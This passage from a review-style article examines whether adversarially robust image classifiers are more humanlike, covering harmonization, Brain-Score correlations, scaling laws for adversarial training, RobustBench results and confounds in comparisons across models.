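Harmonized networks had significantly better adversarial alignment than any other network in the comparison. Adversarially trained networks were a partial exception to the trade-off, combining high tolerance with moderate alignment, but the training greatly reduced their accuracy. *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, the 2025 workshop version by Feng, Linsley and colleagues, likewise reports that both methods improve tolerance and alignment, but only harmonization preserves ImageNet accuracy.

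The alignment gain follows partly from the training method. Harmonization concentrates a network's gradient on the parts of an image that people marked. Attacks follow the gradient, and the test measures whether they fall on the marked parts. The networks did learn something general, since the test photographs were new, but the result doesn't show that they became more humanlike on any other measure. The higher tolerance is better evidence because the loss doesn't directly reward it.

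Raising the weight on the human maps from 1 to 10 increased the match to them from 45.3% to 59.0% in MaxViT Tiny, a small transformer hybrid, and lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 78.6% to 78.1%. In ConvNeXt Tiny, another small network, the match stayed between 71% and 75% over the same range, so most of the benefit had apparently come at the lowest weight.

Linsley and colleagues argue that attacks on harmonized networks would be less dangerous because they would affect people in the same way, but did not show the attacked images to people. A perturbation can fall on a monkey's face and still be too faint to change what anyone sees, so testing this argument would require an experiment like the one by Gaziv and colleagues.

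### Comparing robustness with 105 benchmarks

Alignment with ClickMe maps is only one measure of humanlike vision. Hoak and colleagues attacked 144 models with AutoAttack at three ℓ∞ budgets and compared the models' robust accuracy with their scores on 105 measures from Brain-Score. They divided the measures into three groups: similarity to brain responses, similarity to human behaviour, and performance on engineering tests such as recognising distorted photographs. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each group's average score accounts for.

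| Average score | Attack at 0.25/255 | Attack at 0.5/255 | Attack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain responses | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering tests | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the relationships at 1/255 was statistically significant, although most robust ImageNet models train on a budget four times as large. Hoak and colleagues, like Kong and colleagues, kept the budgets small so that the models' scores would still differ.

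Robust accuracy under a very weak attack is the best predictor in the table but the least interesting, because it depends heavily on clean accuracy. A model can't correctly label an attacked photograph if it already gets the original wrong. Most engineering tests also measure accuracy. The link between robust accuracy and scores on those tests weakens as the attack gets stronger, as one would expect if ordinary accuracy explained it.

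Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. Among the brain measures, the best predictor of robustness at 1/255 was how well a model predicted V2 neurons' responses to images of natural textures. Among the engineering tests, the best predictors used cue-conflict images and rewarded models for choosing the shape. Models that were more robust to weak attacks also tended to behave more like people on silhouettes with scrambled parts. People find these much harder than intact silhouettes, while many networks do almost as well on them. Measures based on fMRI tended to have the most negative correlations with robustness.

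Hoak and colleagues conclude that robust models process texture more like people do and rely more on overall shape. The cue-conflict result fits experiments in which adversarial training alone made networks rely more on shape. But the correlation chart's scale runs from −0.4 to 0.4, so even the "strong" predictors probably account for only about a sixth of the variation.

Testing 105 benchmarks at three budgets also gives 315 chances to find a correlation. If the 144 models were unrelated and there were no real correlations, the largest correlation found would typically be about 0.25. The best predictors probably exceed that, but many of the models are closely related, so chance could produce larger correlations than this calculation suggests.

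The broad pattern also changed between versions of the study. In an earlier version with 118 models, Hoak and colleagues found that brain measures had the steadiest positive correlations with robustness as attacks got stronger, while results for the engineering tests were mixed. In the final version, which added 26 models and used rank correlations instead of ordinary ones, the correlations were steadier for the engineering tests and mixed for the brain measures. A conclusion about which kind of humanlikeness predicts robustness shouldn't depend on such changes.

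At the smallest perturbation budget, 0.25/255, Hoak and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.31 between robustness and their average brain score. Kong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.772 at the same budget, but they looked only at V1. The average brain score also includes V2, V4, IT and fMRI, where robust networks have a weaker or less consistent advantage.

Hoak and colleagues also plotted the models so that those with similar benchmark scores appeared close together. Robust models formed a tight cluster, while vulnerable ones were spread widely. They take this as evidence that particular kinds of alignment lead to robustness, but adversarial training could just as easily have produced both the robustness and the shared profile of scores. Robust networks also make similar decisions to one another without matching monkeys' decisions, so their clustering doesn't show that they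 are close to human vision.

### How far adversarial training scales

In Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the question is how much robustness more computing power can buy. The researchers adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, made by generators of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with

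$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A, α and β are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E′ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B′ and E′ depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. With good images, the most efficient approach was to increase N and D at about the same rate.

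Using these results, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that classified 73.71% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, about 3 points above the previous record. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited compute, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as this network used.

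To find out why perfect robustness seemed out of reach, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would get the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks. The agreement is suggestive, but the predicted limit is extrapolated far beyond any network in the experiment, and the human accuracy is based on three researchers. The 90.46% also isn't people's robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network.

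Some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To identify these, Bartoldson and colleagues had three people and GPT-4 label the images. They called an image valid if at least one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of the four observers labelled it correctly with any level of confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, or about 280 images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label.

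These shared mistakes are evidence of humanlike sensitivity, and they fit the finding that perturbations from robust networks can change the category people see. But they account for only about 11% of the network's failures. In 72% of the failures, the image was still valid, meaning that people could usually recognise the object the network missed.

Removing the invalid images raised the network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. The gap stayed at about 17 points, so invalid images don't explain why the network did worse than people, though they are a reason not to expect a score of 100%.

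### Current robust models

The CIFAR-10 record on the RobustBench leaderboard has moved slowly since then. The 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under AutoAttack. The 2024 network reached 73.71% and was still first in April 2026. The scaling formula would predict this plateau unless compute increased hugely, though researchers may also have lost interest in such a small dataset.

In May 2026, a Swin-L transformer led the ImageNet rankings in *RobustBench*, the public model collection described by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, with 59.68% accuracy under attack at 4/255 and 78.62% on clean images. The collection also contains several sizes of the same architecture from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023).

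| Adversarially trained ConvNeXt | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| Small | 74.10% | 52.42% |
| Base | 75.90% | 56.14% |
| Large | 77.00% | 57.70% |

Larger networks were more accurate and more robust, but the training method can matter more than size. Two versions of the Swin-B transformer, adversarially trained in different ways, scored 38.30% and 56.16% under the same attack. That difference of nearly 18 points is more than twice the gain from the smallest ConvNeXt to the largest.

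### Does ordinary scaling make models robust?

These gains all come from scaling networks that train on adversarial examples. A standard ResNet-50 in the same collection labels 76.52% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly and 0.00% under attack. Training on a huge number of captioned images doesn't seem to fix this, since standard CLIP failed completely under attack in the similarity tests, while the adversarially fine-tuned versions did not.

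A standard network can become more tolerant of attacks while its accuracy under an attack of fixed size stays at zero. If the smallest ℓ∞ change that fools a network grew from 0.2/255 to 0.8/255 on every photograph, the network would be four times as tolerant, but an attack at 4/255 would still succeed every time. The trend that Linsley and colleagues found may therefore be real and still leave a large standard model far less robust than an adversarially trained one.

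Scale helps more when nobody is searching for the change most likely to fool the model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The "attacks" included noise, blur, artistic renditions and geometric patterns laid over the picture. Many were easy to see, and none used the model's gradients. A model failed if it mislabelled an altered photograph after labelling the original correctly.

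The failure rate was about 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. On the fitted trend for data, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion lowers the failure rate from about 36% to 23%. Even this overstates the effect of data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. DINOv2-G, which learned without labels from a carefully selected collection of images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. SigLIP models, which learn from images and captions, had failure rates nearly as low but used about 155 times as much data.

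Zimmerli and colleagues also asked six people to label photographs covered with geometric patterns. People's accuracy stayed above 93% even when the patterns were most opaque, while most of the models often got much worse with even the faintest patterns. A ResNet-50 trained on such patterns improved substantially. The benefits of similar training carried over to patterns with a different structure but not to new colours, so networks can learn to resist one kind of change without acquiring the general tolerance that people have.

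"Robust" covers several abilities, and a network that is better at resisting adversarial attacks can be worse at handling other image distortions. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy fog, a standard network in RobustBench classified 74.4% correctly, compared with 22.0% to 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training did help on average across the benchmark's distortions.

### Why cross-model comparisons are hard to interpret

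Robustness and humanlikeness can correlate because adversarial training makes networks more humanlike, even if further robustness makes no difference. For example, ten standard networks might each have 0% robust accuracy and a humanlikeness score of 0.3, while ten adversarially trained networks have robust accuracies spread evenly from 30% to 60% and each score 0.4 for humanlikeness. The correlation across all 20 networks would be about 0.96, even though humanlikeness doesn't vary with robustness within either group.

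Whether a model was adversarially trained and how robust it is are separate variables, and the evidence linking the first to humanlike vision is much better. Most of the correlation between robustness and recognisable metamers came from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. There was no significant trend in agreement with people across 17 robust models, and prediction of V4 responses peaked at intermediate training budgets.

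Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, so a robust network and its standard counterpart differ in accuracy as well as robustness. Among adversarially trained networks, however, larger ones tend to be both more accurate and more robust, as in the ConvNeXt table. A study that mixes standard and adversarially trained networks can therefore find a positive, negative or negligible relationship between accuracy and robustness, depending on how many of each it includes. Statistically adjusting for accuracy won't reliably correct for this if the relationship differs between the two groups.

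The models also differ in how they were trained. Of the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used to make controversial images, ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule, while the other three trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) with stronger augmentation, meaning more random alterations of the training images. On images targeting other models, ResNet-101 agreed with people more often than the most robust of the four did, but its architecture or milder augmentation could explain this as easily as its lower robustness. Leaderboards also contain many closely related models. Reznik and colleagues started with the 24 highest-ranked models and excluded seven because they were the generating models themselves, smaller versions of them, or models built from their weights.

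Networks can also differ in effective resolution, the finest detail that influences their answers. Two networks may receive the same 224×224 image, but if one has learned to ignore fine detail, it effectively processes a blurrier one. As with V1 prediction, a fair comparison therefore needs a standard network trained on blurred images. Shao, Ren and colleagues describe research that attributes human robustness to reliance on coarse detail, but note that later measurements found that people instead use a narrow band of spatial frequencies.

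A cleaner experiment would train one architecture on the same images with the same augmentation at many perturbation budgets, repeat each run from several starting points, and include blurred and accuracy-matched controls. The budget sweeps on ResNet-50 come closest to this design. In them, V1 prediction and error consistency tend to improve at small budgets and then level off, which suggests that some adversarial training helps but that the benefit does not keep growing with robustness.

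### What this could mean for larger models

Linsley and colleagues see some reason for optimism about scale. Tolerance rose faster among transformers than among earlier networks, and if the trend continues, the attacks needed to fool the largest models may become large enough for people to notice. In that case, ordinary progress would solve much of the security problem without adversarial training. But it would not make the models see as people do, since attacks altered less relevant features as accuracy rose. They therefore want to combine scale with harmonization, and suggest automatically generating human-style importance maps for internet-sized datasets.

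Bartoldson and colleagues are more pessimistic about scale, even with adversarial training. Their formula implies that reaching human-level robustness on tiny photographs is impractical with current methods, so they call for more efficient algorithms and architectures, and for attacks that keep the original object recognisable. The forecast assumes that training methods won't change much. The 18-point gap between two versions of Swin-B shows that a better training method can make a large difference, though such improvements may not continue.

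A third possibility is that larger models will become more humanlike only on the measures their training favours. Harmonization makes the image regions a network is sensitive to more humanlike, adversarial training reduces its sensitivity to small changes, and training on human similarity judgments improves how it groups objects. The weak average correlations between measures across 144 models fit this possibility better than a single underlying property driving them all.

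Larger standard models seem to tolerate visible distortions better and may resist worst-case perturbations modestly better, but high robust accuracy has so far required training for it. Scale clearly raises the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models, but whether it also makes them more humanlike is much less certain. The ConvNeXt family would be a good test because its four sizes share a training recipe and differ by more than 8 points in robust accuracy. Evaluating them on controversial images, metamers and IT recordings would show whether the larger networks are also more humanlike on these measures.
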